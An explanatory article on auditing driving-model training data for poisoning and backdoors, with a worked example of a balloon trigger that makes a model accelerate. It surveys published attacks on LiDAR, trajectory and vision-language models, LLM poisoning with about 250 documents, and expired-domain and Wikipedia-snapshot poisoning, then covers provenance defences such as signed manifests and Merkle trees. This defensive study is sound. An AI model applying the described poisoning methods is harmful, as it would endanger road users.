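# Auditing training data and fine-tuning pipelines for poisoned samples in driving AI

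## Poisoned training data and how driving models are trained

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through its training data. The attacker adds or alters some examples, the developer unknowingly trains on them, and the finished model has a fault that the attacker chose. In a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines poisoning as an attack in which an adversary controls part of the training data. Auditing for poison means searching the data, the labels and the training process for such interference, preferably before the model is used on the road.

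Automated vehicles once ran on separate modules for perception, prediction, planning and control. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes the move to end-to-end models, which map sensor inputs directly to driving actions. Some newer systems use a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and outputs text or, in driving, a manoeuvre or path. Such a model learns from examples, rather than from a rule written by an engineer, to slow down for a child near the kerb. Someone who changes the examples can therefore change how the vehicle drives without changing the code.

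### From the car to the training set

A camera clip used to train a driving model, such as a few seconds of a car braking hard behind a delivery van, passes through several stages. The open-source *Mcity Data Engine* (2025) covers acquisition, storage, selection, labelling, training, validation and deployment. Commercial developers run their own versions of this pipeline, and different people and programs can alter the clip at each stage.

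Xu and colleagues describe a scheme in which on-board software saves footage when something notable happens, such as emergency braking, a sharp turn or a close encounter. The software checks clocks and calibration, compresses the file, removes personal details as far as it can and uploads the clip according to priority and bandwidth. The driver, the supplier of the recording software and anyone who stages a scene in front of the car can all influence the uploaded data.

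A second selection follows in the cloud. According to *An Overview about Emerging Technologies of Autonomous Driving* (2023), clips from test vehicles and from customers' cars alike wait in temporary storage for it. Software does much of the choosing. Waymo (2026), the robotaxi company, uses an AI "critic" to examine the millions of road miles that its cars drive each week and pick out undesirable behaviour. Xu and colleagues propose a score for a scene's training value:

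$$V(s) = w_r R(s) + w_u U(s) + w_d D(s)$$

Here $R$ measures how dangerous the scene is, $U$ how uncertain the current model is about it, and $D$ how far it lies from the existing training data, while the weights $w$ set the relative importance of the three. The formula makes sense for finding rare hazards, but it would also give a high score to a near miss that somebody staged with an odd object in view. Selecting data this way therefore doesn't defend against poisoning and could help poisoned samples get into the training set.

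The clip then needs a label, which is the answer the model should learn to give. Sometimes the recording supplies it. According to the conference organiser AI Engineer, the training targets for EMMA, a driving model built on Google's Gemini, are the positions the car went on to occupy over the next few seconds, so nobody has to draw the correct path by hand. For drives that Waymo's critic flags, Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes generating better alternatives to the poor behaviour and training on those, so the target may be a path that no car ever drove.

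Other labels come from a second model. NVIDIA offers Alpamayo 2 Super, an open 34-billion-parameter driving model, as an automatic labeller that explains which objects in a scene caused which driving decision. Another NVIDIA model compared its labels with expert annotations on 8,000 internal clips and gave them a similarity score of 0.652, compared with 0.450 for a general-purpose model. The score is not an error rate, but it suggests that a reviewer would find many innocent disagreements and could mistake a planted label for one of them. NVIDIA has also released an open-source pipeline that produces such labels from raw recordings without human annotation, according to Verdict's *Nvidia rolls out 32bn-parameter Alpamayo 2 Super for robotaxis*.

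People check only some of the automatic labels. Xu and colleagues recommend automatic labelling with sampled inspection, followed by careful annotation of the most valuable scenes. Under that approach, most clips would enter training without anyone having looked at them. Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues at the chip maker Qualcomm note in *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) that human review is slow because the labelling model's errors are unpredictable, and they add automated quality checks. The reviewers may not work for the developer. Several companies interviewed for *Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021) said they often outsourced labelling to specialist firms or used crowdsourcing platforms.

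### Training, fine-tuning and release

Developers divide the labelled clips into a training set, a development set for tuning settings, and a test set held back for the final measurement. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until the model's outputs come close to the labels.

Few developers of vision-language driving models need to train one from scratch. They take an existing base model and fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller dataset for a particular task. Waymo trains its driving vision-language model using Gemini and fine-tunes it on the company's own driving data. Developers without a partner that supplies a base model can download one, but they often can't inspect how it was trained. *Learning to Drive in a Day* (KE:SAI, 2026) notes that NVIDIA published the weights of the earlier Alpamayo 1 but neither its 80,000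 hours of training data nor its training recipe. Developers who download those weights start with whatever the model learned from that data, including anything harmful.

Large models are too slow for a car's computer. Waymo therefore trains large "teacher" models, then distils them by training smaller "student" models to imitate them. NVIDIA suggests using its model as a teacher, an evaluator, a labeller and a starting point for fine-tuning. This saves work, but a compromised model could then affect four stages of the pipeline.

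In the release procedure described in Xu and colleagues' survey, engineers record the data version and training settings for each candidate model, then test it offline and on replayed drives. They release the new version to a limited fleet or region first and switch back to the old one if safety metrics worsen. According to *Expanding the Classical V-Model for the Development of Complex Systems Incorporating AI* (2025), Tesla retrains and tests a network before redeploying it in "shadow mode", in which the network runs on the car without steering it. Waymo tests changes in simulation and releases them only after finding no unreasonable risk under its safety framework. Its cars also have a separate validation layer that checks the paths the driving model proposes.

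### A balloon at the roadside

In *Physical Backdoor Attack can Jeopardize Driving with Vision-Large-Language Models*, Ni, Ye and colleagues (2024) built driving models that behaved normally until an everyday object, such as a red balloon or a football, came into view, and then advised sudden acceleration. They assumed the attacker supplied the model and fully controlled its training. The definitions that follow assume a weaker attacker, who can only secretly add clips to a developer's training data. The numbers that follow are invented.

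The attacker takes 250 street scenes in which the car ought to slow down, edits a red balloon onto a railing in each, and changes the label to "accelerate". Each altered clip is a **poisoned sample**, a training example that someone has added or altered to change what the model learns. If the developer trains on a million clips, the **poisoning rate**, the share of the training set that is poisoned, is 0.025%. If the model learns to associate the balloon with accelerating, it has a **backdoor**, a learned behaviour that stays hidden until a particular cue appears in the input. That cue is the **trigger**. Here it is the balloon, but it can also be a pattern, a word or a whole traffic situation. NIST adds that the trigger must be rare in normal operation, or users would notice the fault. A balloon on a railing is rare enough, unlike a lit brake light.

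To measure how often the attack works, a tester shows the model 200 new scenes that contain the balloon and call for braking. The **attack success rate** is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted, so if the model advises acceleration in 150 of these scenes, the rate is 75%. An attack can also aim to delay the model's answers on the road rather than cause a collision. In *Natural Reflection Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Model for Autonomous Driving*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) used faint reflections as triggers to make a model produce a long preamble before answering. They poisoned 10% of the training images by default, counted an attack as successful when the preamble appeared, and measured results on clean and triggered images separately.

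A reviewer who opened one of the 250 clips would see that its label was wrong. In a **clean-label poison**, by contrast, the label or caption looks correct to a human reader. The attacker could hang a balloon beside an empty road, record a drive past it while speeding up, and submit the clip. The label "accelerate" would correctly describe what the car did, and accelerating would be reasonable there. If enough such clips enter the training set, the model may learn to treat the balloon itself as a reason to accelerate. NIST notes that clean-label attacks typically need more poisoned samples to work but assume a more realistic attacker. They suit driving data particularly well because a label taken from the car's own later movement always describes that movement correctly.

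### Errors, bias and misleading signs

Training sets contain many accidental errors. The 2021 interview study cites research that found many manual labelling mistakes in well-known image collections. An annotator who accidentally marks a cyclist as a pedestrian has damaged the data without poisoning it. Such mistakes tend to vary, whereas the balloon clips all push the model the same way. This difference is useful but not always reliable, because an automatic labeller with a systematic flaw can make the same mistake thousands of times, and an auditor looking only at the labels may be unable to tell that from an attack.

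Bias here means a lopsided or incomplete dataset. Abbaspour and colleagues give the example of a dataset with no night scenes for a car meant to drive at night. Every label in it may be right, but the model will probably do badly after dark, and a test with night scenes will show it. An attacker who plants a backdoor tries to keep the failure from showing up in tests.

An attack on the finished car, which NIST calls evasion and places at the deployment stage, does not alter the training data. For example, an attacker can design a sticker that exploits an existing weakness in a network trained on clean data and makes it misread a stop sign. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), the first work to plant backdoors in image classifiers through poisoned data, makes the same distinction. Its experiments also used stickers on stop signs, but the network had learned to respond to the sticker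 during training, so the attacker could freely choose an inconspicuous one. The two attacks can look identical from the street, but a data audit can find traces only of the backdoor.

### Why a held-out test misses the backdoor

Gu and colleagues describe a cautious customer who holds back a validation set, measures the delivered model's accuracy on it, and accepts the model if its accuracy reaches a target. This check catches cruder poisoning that degrades the whole model, which NIST observes shows up in ordinary performance metrics. But an attacker who plants a backdoor has a strong incentive to keep accuracy on normal inputs high so that the model passes.

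Suppose the test set holds 10,000 clips and an honest model gets 9,600 right, or 96%. The backdoored model drives just as well when there is no balloon. If no test clip shows one, it also gets 9,600 right. In general the measured accuracy is

$$A = (1-q)\,a + q\,b$$

where $q$ is the share of test clips that contain the trigger, $a$ is the accuracy without the trigger and $b$ the accuracy with it. When $q$ is zero, $b$ drops out. The model could fail on every balloon in the world and still score 96%.

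A larger random sample of traffic helps very little. If one clip in 100,000 contains a roadside balloon, a 10,000-clip test has about a 90% chance of containing none. If the test does include one and the model fails on it, the score falls from 96.00% to 95.99%. Chance variation in a test of this size is around 0.2 percentage points, twenty times that drop.

The test set may also be poisoned, because developers often split one pool of data into training and test sets. If they set aside 10,000 clips at random from the pool that holds the attacker's 250, on average two or three poisoned clips will land in the test set, with "accelerate" labelled as the correct answer. On those clips, the backdoored model gains points for accelerating, and a model without the backdoor loses points for driving correctly. Abbaspour and colleagues advise against splitting neighbouring video frames, or data from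 the same streets, between the two sets, because overlap inflates scores. The same separation would also help against poisoning if the attacker's clips share a place or a source.

Routine data checks can also miss the backdoor. NVIDIA engineers on an older project added new recordings in small batches, trained a preliminary model and examined a batch more closely if performance fell, according to *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (2020). The balloon clips would not lower performance. Simulation, shadow mode and limited release expose the model to far more situations than a fixed test does, but they too reveal the backdoor only if the trigger appears. An independent layer like Waymo's could in principle reject a dangerous path whatever caused it, though Waymo describes no trial of that layer against a backdoored model.

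### What an audit adds

An audit can reveal a trigger that testing misses, because testers only try the inputs they think of. The auditor checks where each clip came from, who changed it, whether its label matches the other sensor recordings, which base model the developer used and what went into the fine-tuning. The test set may not include the balloon, but the training data must contain the 250 clips that trained the model to respond to it. If the auditor finds those clips, testers know which trigger to try. The auditor can't find them if they are in the training data of a downloaded base model and the supplier keeps that data private.

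Two figures describe how well a detection method works. **Recall** is the share of poisoned samples that it finds. A method that finds 200 of the 250 balloon clips has a recall of 80%. The **false-positive rate** is the share of clean samples that it wrongly flags. At a rate of 1%, a method would flag about 10,000 of the 999,750 clean clips in the example, and somebody would have to review them. Both figures are needed to judge a method, because one that flags every sample has perfect recall.

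Many detection methods compare embeddings rather than raw images. An **embedding** is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that a trained network uses to represent an image, text or other input. Inputs that the network treats as similar get similar embeddings, so a program can search a million clips for unusual clusters, or for images whose embeddings are far from those of their captions. An embedding captures only the features its network has learned to detect. If the trigger in the poisoned clips is a balloon and the embedding doesn't capture balloons, this search can't distinguish those clips from ordinary street scenes.

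An audit also depends on documentation. Xu and colleagues recommend a version history that records each clip's source, the reasons for adding or removing it, and the models trained on each version of the data. They find that current practice is fragmented, version records are incomplete, and additions and removals are hard to trace. Without those records, an auditor who finds a suspicious clip cannot easily tell which other clips came from the same source or which released models were trained on it.

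## What poisoning attacks on driving data have achieved

Before planning an audit, auditors have to decide how small an attack it should detect and which traces to look for. Published experiments help with both decisions. Researchers have planted backdoors in object detectors, vision-language driving models and software that predicts how other vehicles will move, usually with little loss of performance on ordinary inputs. They used public datasets and fairly small models, and their assumptions about what the attacker can change varied widely. An attacker who can only place objects in front of a recording car leaves different traces from one who can edit the labels.

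### Altered recordings with correct labels

Parsons and Li (2026), in *MIRAGE*, attacked a detector that uses LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses and records each scene as a cloud of points. Their attacker can add training samples but knows nothing about the detector and cannot change the labels. They inserted a small cluster of extra points on some of the cars in KITTI, a public driving dataset. Every car kept its correct label and bounding box, the frame that marks an object's position and size.

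A widely used detector called PointPillars learned from this data to treat the cluster as a sign of a car. With 0.5% of the training data poisoned, the attack succeeded 73% of the time, causing the detector to classify pedestrians and cyclists carrying the cluster as cars. In some scenes the detector missed them or reported cars that did not exist. On untouched scenes it performed about as well as a clean model. A reviewer who compares labels with objects would find nothing wrong in the poisoned scans, but the points include a small structure that ordinary cars don't have.

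Parsons and Li consider this kind of attack more realistic than one that changes labels, because they expect reviewers to catch changed labels. That assumption is fair when people check the labels, but weaker for fleet data, where software labels most clips and people inspect only a sample.

Clean-label attacks also work on models that combine images and text. In *CBV*, Guo, Qin and colleagues (2026) assumed an attacker who publishes a poisoned dataset and has no further influence on training. They altered the images but not the accompanying text, and reported success rates above 80% across four vision-language models, which otherwise kept their normal abilities. The altered images look natural to a person, and the changes are confined to the part of the picture that matters most for its meaning. The study used general photographs, so it shows that the attack is possible on this type of model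 but does not measure its success rate in driving.

### Extra data made from poisoned data

Developers often enlarge a dataset through data augmentation, which means generating variations of existing samples. Some earlier work suggested that augmentation dilutes poison, since generated samples tend to reproduce common features and lose rare ones. Lazrag, Gonzalez-Manzano and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in one setting in *Assessing the Operational Impact of Poisoning Attacks over Augmented 3D Point Cloud*.

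In one study, the attacker adds damaged 3D shapes to a public dataset and keeps the labels correct. The researchers took 3,000 shapes from two classes of object and mixed shapes with half of their points missing into one class. They trained one classifier directly on this poisoned set and a second on shapes from a generative network that had learned from it. At a poisoning rate of 10%, the poison caused the first classifier to miss an additional 1.2% of all test objects and the second an additional 6.4%. At 40%, the figures were 5.8% and 17.6%. Only half of the test objects belonged to the attacked class, so at the 40% rate the second classifier newly missed about 35% of that class.

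These shapes all came from ModelNet, a library of computer-designed objects, and not from roads as the paper's title suggests. The researchers used the driving dataset nuScenes only to inform a separate model of how errors might spread through a vehicle. In that model, the chance of disturbed decision-making was 4% without augmentation and 13% with it, but the researchers set some of the model's key values by hand. They did not test a backdoor. The poisoned classifiers failed on ordinary test objects, and counting the points in each training shape would expose the damaged ones.

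The experiment is still a good reason not to count augmentation as a defence. It also suggests that an auditor could delete every damaged original but leave the shapes generated from them in the training set.

### Altered labels in LiDAR and trajectory data

An attacker who can change labels as well as recordings can train a model directly on wrong answers. In *MOBA*, Chaturvedi, Bagwe and colleagues (2025) considered an attacker who alters part of a public LiDAR dataset before a developer downloads it. The attacker has no access to the detector but knows the wavelength of the LiDAR's laser, which manufacturers often publish. They poisoned 15% of the KITTI training data, or about 557 of 3,712 scans, by adding a simulated sign to the rear windows of vehicles and shrinking or removing the vehicles' bounding boxes.

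The researchers built a real sign that looked like a "Baby on Board" sticker, fixed it to a vehicle and made about 500 recordings with a LiDAR sensor and a camera at various distances and angles. The attack success rate was between 90% and 94% on three LiDAR detectors and 96% on a fourth model that also used camera images. Precision on clean data stayed at around 90%. Two earlier attacks, which the researchers rebuilt with the same sign, had success rates of 34% to 50%.

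In the main test, the researchers tried to make the detector draw the box around the vehicle too small, and they defined success as the proportion by which the box shrank. A 94% success rate therefore means the box shrank by 94%, not that 94% of vehicles vanished. When they tried to make the boxes disappear on one of the detectors, 95% did.

The sign's appearance mattered less than how it reflected the laser. Paper versions that looked similar succeeded only about half the time. An auditor who looks only at camera images could therefore mistake the trigger for an ordinary sticker. Comparing the images with their labels reveals more, because a poisoned label has no box for a car that the image clearly shows.

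In trajectory prediction, which estimates where nearby road users will go over the next few seconds, a trigger can be a manoeuvre rather than an object. In one example from *Manipulating Trajectory Prediction with Backdoors*, Messaoud, Grosse and colleagues (2023) paired a braking vehicle with a curved path in the training data, and the model learned to predict the curve when a vehicle braked that way. It still predicted normal traffic well. The trigger worked even when the braking vehicle was behind the one whose path the model was predicting, where it should have had little influence. Braking and turning are both common, so an auditor would have to notice that they occur together too often.

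### Altered answers in vision-language data

Liu and colleagues used DriveLM, a public collection of driving images with questions and answers, for their reflection attack. The attacker can edit both the images and the answers that a developer uses for fine-tuning. At the default poisoning rate of 10%, the success rate depended on which object the reflection showed and which preamble the attacker wanted. It ranged from 0% to 46% on Qwen2-VL, a model with two billion parameters, and from 13% to 43% on the larger LLaMA-Adapter.

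The attack succeeded much more often when the researchers poisoned more of the images. On LLaMA-Adapter, its success rate was below 3% when they poisoned 5% of the images and between 61% and 71% when they poisoned 20%. Over the same range of poisoning rates, a combined score for answer quality fell from about 58 to 55 out of 100. The paper gives identical results for two different preambles at three of the four poisoning rates, so the researchers probably did not measure them separately.

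The harm is also less certain than the success rate suggests. In one setting the average answer grew from 177 to 229 words, but Liu and colleagues did not measure how much later a car would brake. The answers usually stayed correct. Even an auditor who missed a faint reflection in the images would almost certainly notice the same irrelevant opening in a tenth of the answers.

Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving via Graffiti and Cross-Lingual*, combined two triggers: graffiti on a wall and a question in Chinese where the model normally receives English. They tested the attack on two small driving models, using the version of DriveLM built on nuScenes images. It succeeded on both in 75% of cases at a poisoning rate of 2.5% and in 100% at 10%. Questions without the triggers almost never set it off.

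Most of that success came from the language switch. Averaged over three poisoning rates, graffiti alone worked in 30% of cases on the smaller model and 12% on the larger one, while the language switch alone worked in 85% and 95%. On the larger model, adding graffiti to the language switch lowered the average to 90%. All the success rates reported for single settings are multiples of five percentage points, which would fit a test with as few as 20 triggered questions.

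Wang and colleagues also claim that the backdoor improved the model's normal answers. Some measures of overlap with the reference answers rose, but two others fell slightly on both models. A developer watching those scores would see no clear warning. The attack would be easier to spot in the data, since Chinese questions stand out in an English dataset. Wang and colleagues call the attack data poisoning, but it assumes more access than that name suggests. Someone who only supplies data can't decide how the model is fine-tuned or how much weight the poisoned samples get, and their method specifies both.

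*BackdoorVLM* (2025), a broader comparison, supports the finding about text. It covers 12 attacks on two general vision-language models, with about 1% of the fine-tuning data poisoned. In most of these attacks, the attacker can add samples but not interfere with training. Text triggers worked almost every time when the aim was to make the model refuse a request or add a sentence to its answer. Image triggers ranged from failing completely to working nearly 100% of the time. When the poisoned samples contained both kinds of trigger, the models mostly learned the text and ignored the image.

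Making a model mistake one thing for another was harder. No attack in the comparison succeeded in more than 78% of cases, and many succeeded far less often. This is probably the most worrying kind of attack on a car, because it includes making the model mistake a pedestrian for something harmless. On ordinary questions about images, the poisoned models scored about 1.5 points lower than the originals. Some of that loss may come from the fine-tuning itself, which the originals had not gone through.

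These experiments used general images. Text triggers worked best in them, but they are harder than visual triggers to deliver from outside a car. A stranger can put an object beside the road but usually can't change the text that the car's software sends to its model. A text trigger would need another route, such as a passenger's spoken request.

### Forty-eight relabelled trucks

*Poisoned Acoustics* (Dahme, 2025) tests an attack that changes only labels, using about 9,600 sound clips of single vehicles recorded by fixed microphones at road junctions in Melbourne. Dahme assumes an attacker who can write to some unprotected part of the training pipeline, as an employee or a labelling contractor might. Relabelling 48 trucks as cars affected 0.5% of the dataset but about 26% of the truck examples used for training. A small network trained on the poisoned data classified 95.7% of test trucks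 as cars, while its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%.

This fault needs no trigger, because the network fails on ordinary trucks. Dahme added a trigger in a second experiment and it made no difference. The failure is hard to see in overall accuracy because trucks are rare, just as a backdoor is hard to see when its trigger is rare. Trucks make up about 2.7% of the test set, so getting every one wrong can lower accuracy by no more than that share. Errors on cyclists or animals in a driving dataset are likewise limited by each class's share. Unlike a backdoor, this failure shows up as soon as a tester checks accuracy for each class. The poisoned data contains clips that sound like trucks but are labeled "car".

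Some of the figures are inconsistent. Trucks made up 2.7% of the data, so misclassifying 95.7% of them should have cut accuracy by about 2.6 points if the clean network had recognised most of them. Accuracy didn't change, which suggests that the clean network was already getting most trucks wrong in some other way. It was not a strong network to begin with, since a program that always answered "car" would have scored about 84%. The largest trial also lists 192 relabelled trucks, although the training set held only about 182. Rare classes are easy to attack, but the number 48 is a poor guide to how much poison a real attack would need.

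### A fixed number or a fixed share

A much larger experiment on language models raised the possibility that the number of poisoned samples matters more than their share of the training data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes a joint study by Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters and planted a backdoor that made them produce gibberish after a particular phrase. About 250 poisoned documents were enough at every model size, but 100 did not work reliably. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only about 0.00016% of the largest models' training text.

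An audit has to consider whether an attack needs a fixed poisoning rate or a fixed number of poisoned samples. If it needs a fixed rate, a developer who collects ten times as much data forces the attacker to plant ten times as many samples. If it needs a fixed number, the extra data gives no protection and makes the poison harder to find, because false alarms grow with the dataset while the number of poisoned samples stays the same.

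Nobody has shown that driving models follow the same rule, and the experiments above can't show whether they do. Where the researchers varied the amount of poison, they kept the dataset the same size, so the number and share of poisoned clips rose together. To separate the two, someone would have to keep the number of poisoned clips constant while training on increasingly large driving datasets.

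There are also reasons to expect a different result. A phrase has the same characters every time, whereas a balloon looks different with distance, angle and light. Gibberish is easier to teach than a wrong manoeuvre in a particular kind of scene. It is also unclear what corresponds to a document, since one ten-second clip can contain hundreds of almost identical frames.

In the benchmark on general images, the number of poisoned examples an attack needed could depend on the trigger. Poisoning 1% of the data, or roughly 200 examples, was enough for most text triggers. In one model, a small image patch meant to make the model refuse a request almost always failed at that rate but succeeded more than 99% of the time at 5%. A cautious auditor should still plan to look for a few hundred samples, however large the dataset, because no result on driving data rules out an attack of that size.

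### Computer edits, physical objects and production vehicles

Most of these attacks existed only in computer files. Liu and colleagues overlaid the reflections digitally, and Wang and colleagues used an image generator to draw the graffiti. Parsons and Li inserted the extra points by computer and say that whether a physical version would be practical remains an open question.

The sign that Chaturvedi and colleagues fixed to a vehicle is the best-documented physical trigger among the LiDAR attacks. Parsons and Li also cite earlier work with physical triggers on LiDAR detection, traffic-light recognition and lane detection. Even in the sign attack, the poisoned training samples were digital edits, and the detectors processed recordings without steering a car.

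These experiments are still far from an attack on a fleet. An attacker who stages a scene would need a car to record it, the selection software to keep it, the labelling to preserve the association the attacker intended, and the final model to learn that association from among millions of other clips. None of these experiments followed a staged object through all of those steps or tested the clean-label attack best suited to fleet data, in which the label comes from the recording car's own movement.

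None of the studies documents a poisoned model in a production vehicle. The researchers trained the models they attacked. The lack of documented cases is weak evidence that such attacks are rare, because a crash caused by a backdoor could look like an ordinary perception error unless investigators examined the training data.

### Entry points ranked by the access they need

The table lists the ways into a driving model's training, starting with the one that requires the least access.

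| Entry point | Who could use it | Evidence so far | Where to look for a trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| The scene in front of a recording car | Anyone on the road | Parsons and Li propose it but tested edited files | Only in what the recording shows |
| Recordings in a shared dataset | A contributor or the dataset's host | Backdoors by Parsons and Li and, on general photographs, Guo and colleagues | Differences from the original files, if someone kept them |
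| Recordings and labels in a shared dataset | The publisher or a supplier of labelled data | Chaturvedi and colleagues, with a physical trigger; Liu and colleagues, with a digital one | The same differences, and labels that contradict the recording |
| Labels inside the developer's pipeline | An employee or a labelling contractor | Dahme, on traffic sounds and with doubtful figures | The history of label changes, and accuracy for each class |
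| The training run or the finished model | The supplier of a base model | The balloon backdoor by Ni and colleagues | Possibly nowhere in the data the developer holds |

Wang and colleagues fall between the third and the last row, because their attacker edits data but also needs influence over the fine-tuning.

Staging a scene for a car to record is the easiest way to poison driving data, but it has the weakest evidence behind it. It would also be the hardest attack to catch by checking file histories, because the developer receives a genuine, unedited recording, perhaps with a correct label. Records of where clips came from can still help if several suspicious clips share a driver, street or date. Attacks that change files or labels later in the pipeline leave more traces, provided that the developer kept the originals and recorded each change.

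## Tracing where every sample came from

The auditor first checks whether the developer can show where each clip came from and who or what has changed it since. A **provenance record** holds that information. This step needs no detection algorithm.

Developers need to start recording each sample's origin early, because they often can't reconstruct it afterwards. For example, *Dataset Collections* (2026), a study of 3D medical images, found that public datasets often lack stable identifiers and details of earlier cropping or resampling. It therefore treats later attempts to find reused scans as an imperfect solution.

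### Hashes, signatures and the chain of custody

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a file's contents. SHA-256, a widely used method, turns a file of any size into a string of 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file that gives that string too. Changing a single pixel in a clip gives a completely different hash, but so does a harmless change to its compression or metadata.

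Older hashes such as MD5 are weaker. *Trainwreck* (2023), a study of an attack that damages image classifiers, warns that an attacker may be able to make poisoned files match the MD5 hashes of the originals. The known practical attack on MD5 is narrower, because the attacker has to prepare both files. A dishonest data supplier could do that, submitting a clean clip for inspection and later replacing it with a poisoned clip that has the same hash.

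In a well-run pipeline, the car's software hashes each clip when recording it. The software lists the day's clips in a manifest, with each clip's hash, vehicle, time and place, and signs the manifest with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the private key's holder signed the manifest and that it hasn't changed since. Without the signature, an intruder who swapped a clip could calculate the new hash and edit the manifest to match.

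Each new manifest also includes the hash of the previous one. If someone edits Tuesday's manifest, its hash no longer matches the one recorded in Wednesday's. An insider with the signing key could rebuild every manifest from Tuesday onwards, so the developer should regularly give the latest hash to someone outside the company.

The result is a chain of custody, an unbroken record of who held the data and what they did to it. *AI Data Security* (2025) recommends a similar system, a signed ledger that people can add to but not rewrite, in which whoever revises the data signs the revision. The US National Security Agency wrote the document with the cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the UK.

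Labels need the same protection. A log should record each label change with the clip's hash, the old and new labels, the time, and the person or exact model version responsible. If a contractor relabelled 48 trucks as cars, as in Dahme's experiment, a search for truck-to-car changes would list all 48 under one account. If an automatic labeller proved faulty, auditors could use the same log to find every label it had produced.

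Routine steps such as compressing a clip or removing personal details change the file's hash, so the record should link each new file to its parent and name the program that made it. NSA and its partners recommend storing every permanently resized, cropped or flipped copy as a new entry. An auditor who finds a poisoned original can then follow the links to the samples that augmentation generated from it.

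Just before training, a program recalculates the hashes and compares them with the signed manifests. The agencies advise developers to check the database's certificate at this point and, if the check fails, to abort the run and audit the whole database. Recalculating the file hashes is a stronger check because it covers the data the model will learn from. *Trainwreck* also recommends keeping a master copy known to be clean, which lets the developer restore an altered file as well as detect it.

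### A Merkle tree with four files

A million clips produce a million hashes. A Merkle tree combines them into one. Suppose a dataset has four clips with hashes $h_1$ to $h_4$. A program joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and then hashes the two results together:

$$h_{12}=H(h_1 \,\|\, h_2), \qquad h_{34}=H(h_3 \,\|\, h_4), \qquad r=H(h_{12} \,\|\, h_{34})$$

Here $H$ is the hash function and $\|$ joins two strings end to end. The final value $r$, called the root, depends on all four clips. If the developer signs $r$, the signature covers the whole dataset.

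If someone edits clip 3, its hash $h_3$ changes, and so do $h_{34}$ and the root $r$. The auditor sees that the root is wrong, finds that $h_{12}$ still matches but $h_{34}$ does not, and then checks $h_3$ and $h_4$ against the recorded values to identify the altered clip. Finding a single change in a tree of a million clips takes about 20 such steps.

The tree also lets a supplier prove that clip 3 belongs to the dataset without handing over the rest. The supplier provides the clip, $h_4$ and $h_{12}$, and the auditor uses them to calculate the root and compares it with the signed one. For a million clips, the proof needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. The proof doesn't show that the other clips are harmless.

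### What a signature leaves open

A valid signature shows that data has not changed since someone signed it, but not that the data was clean at that moment. The car will hash and sign a staged balloon clip like any other recording, and the clip will pass every later check. Clips that a supplier poisons before signing will also pass.

NSA and its partners acknowledge that content credentials, which are signed details about a media file's origin and edits, give context but can't by themselves establish that the content is true. The agencies also suggest requiring suppliers to certify that their data and models are free from known compromised data, but a supplier who had never checked for poisoned samples could truthfully certify this because the statement covers only known compromises.

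Wikipedia data can already be poisoned when the official snapshot is taken. Snapshots are published at predictable times, so an attacker can edit an article shortly beforehand and leave moderators too little time to undo the change. A hash check would not detect the edit, because the official snapshot itself contains it. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) estimated in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5% of English articles this way, ignoring obstacles such as limits on editing. They suggested holding each snapshot back while trusted moderators correct it.

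### Datasets made of web links

Some large datasets contain only web links and captions, and users download the images themselves. Fleet recordings aren't distributed as links, but the base models that developers fine-tune for driving may have been trained on such datasets.

The content behind a link can change after the curator has checked it. Domains expire, and whoever buys one can put new images at the old addresses. Carlini and colleagues calculated that for $60 a year, an attacker could control 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its roughly 400 million image links. In a separate test, they replaced 1,000 images in their own copy, left the captions unchanged, and trained a model on it. The attack made the model misclassify a chosen image 60% of the time.

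They found no evidence that anyone had used this attack. In a dataset of 3.3 million images, only one domain had changed both its owner and its images in a suspicious way, and it belonged to a speculator who used it to show advertisements.

The remedy requires the curator to publish a hash of each image and the user's software to reject any image that doesn't match. One LAION release included hashes, but only of the link and caption text, so users couldn't check the images against them. Two older face datasets included hashes of their images, but only one of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset checked them.

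Practice has since improved, though unevenly. After the researchers warned the maintainers, six datasets added SHA-256 hashes of their images, and the researchers added an optional check to the most popular download tool. Three large datasets released after the first version of the paper had no hashes. *DataComp* (2023) supplied a hash for each of its 12.8 billion images and described the hashes as a safeguard against poisoning. *CHICO* (2026), a collection of cultural heritage records, also publishes links with checksums. Users of these datasets still have to download the images from the web.

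Strict checking also throws away a lot of good data. When Carlini and colleagues downloaded the 3.3 million images again five years later, 2.9 million were still online but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Most of the rest had probably changed for innocent reasons, such as resizing. A perceptual hash, which stays nearly the same after resizing, would keep more of them, but an attacker can design a poisoned image to match a clean image's hash.

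A link's content can also change before the curator first downloads it. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) notes that curators take links from archived web pages, so a site's owner may already have replaced the image that the caption described. The curator would then publish a hash that matches the replacement image instead of the original.

### Bills of materials and official guidance

A company that buys a dataset or model needs a summary of these records that its own software can check. Software suppliers already provide a bill of materials, which lists a program's components and where they came from. *Towards Traceability in Data Ecosystems using a Bill of Materials Model* (2019) applied the idea to data. A later version, DataBOM, records a dataset's identifiers, licence, parent datasets, processing history and the people responsible, according to *A Survey on Mapping Digital Systems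 with Bill of Materials* (2026).

*Blockchain-Enabled Accountability in Data Supply Chain* (2024) proposes keeping DataBOM entries on a blockchain, a shared ledger that is hard to rewrite. This could help when many companies contribute data and don't trust one another to keep the record. A single developer can get much of the same protection from signed manifests and an outside copy of the latest hash.

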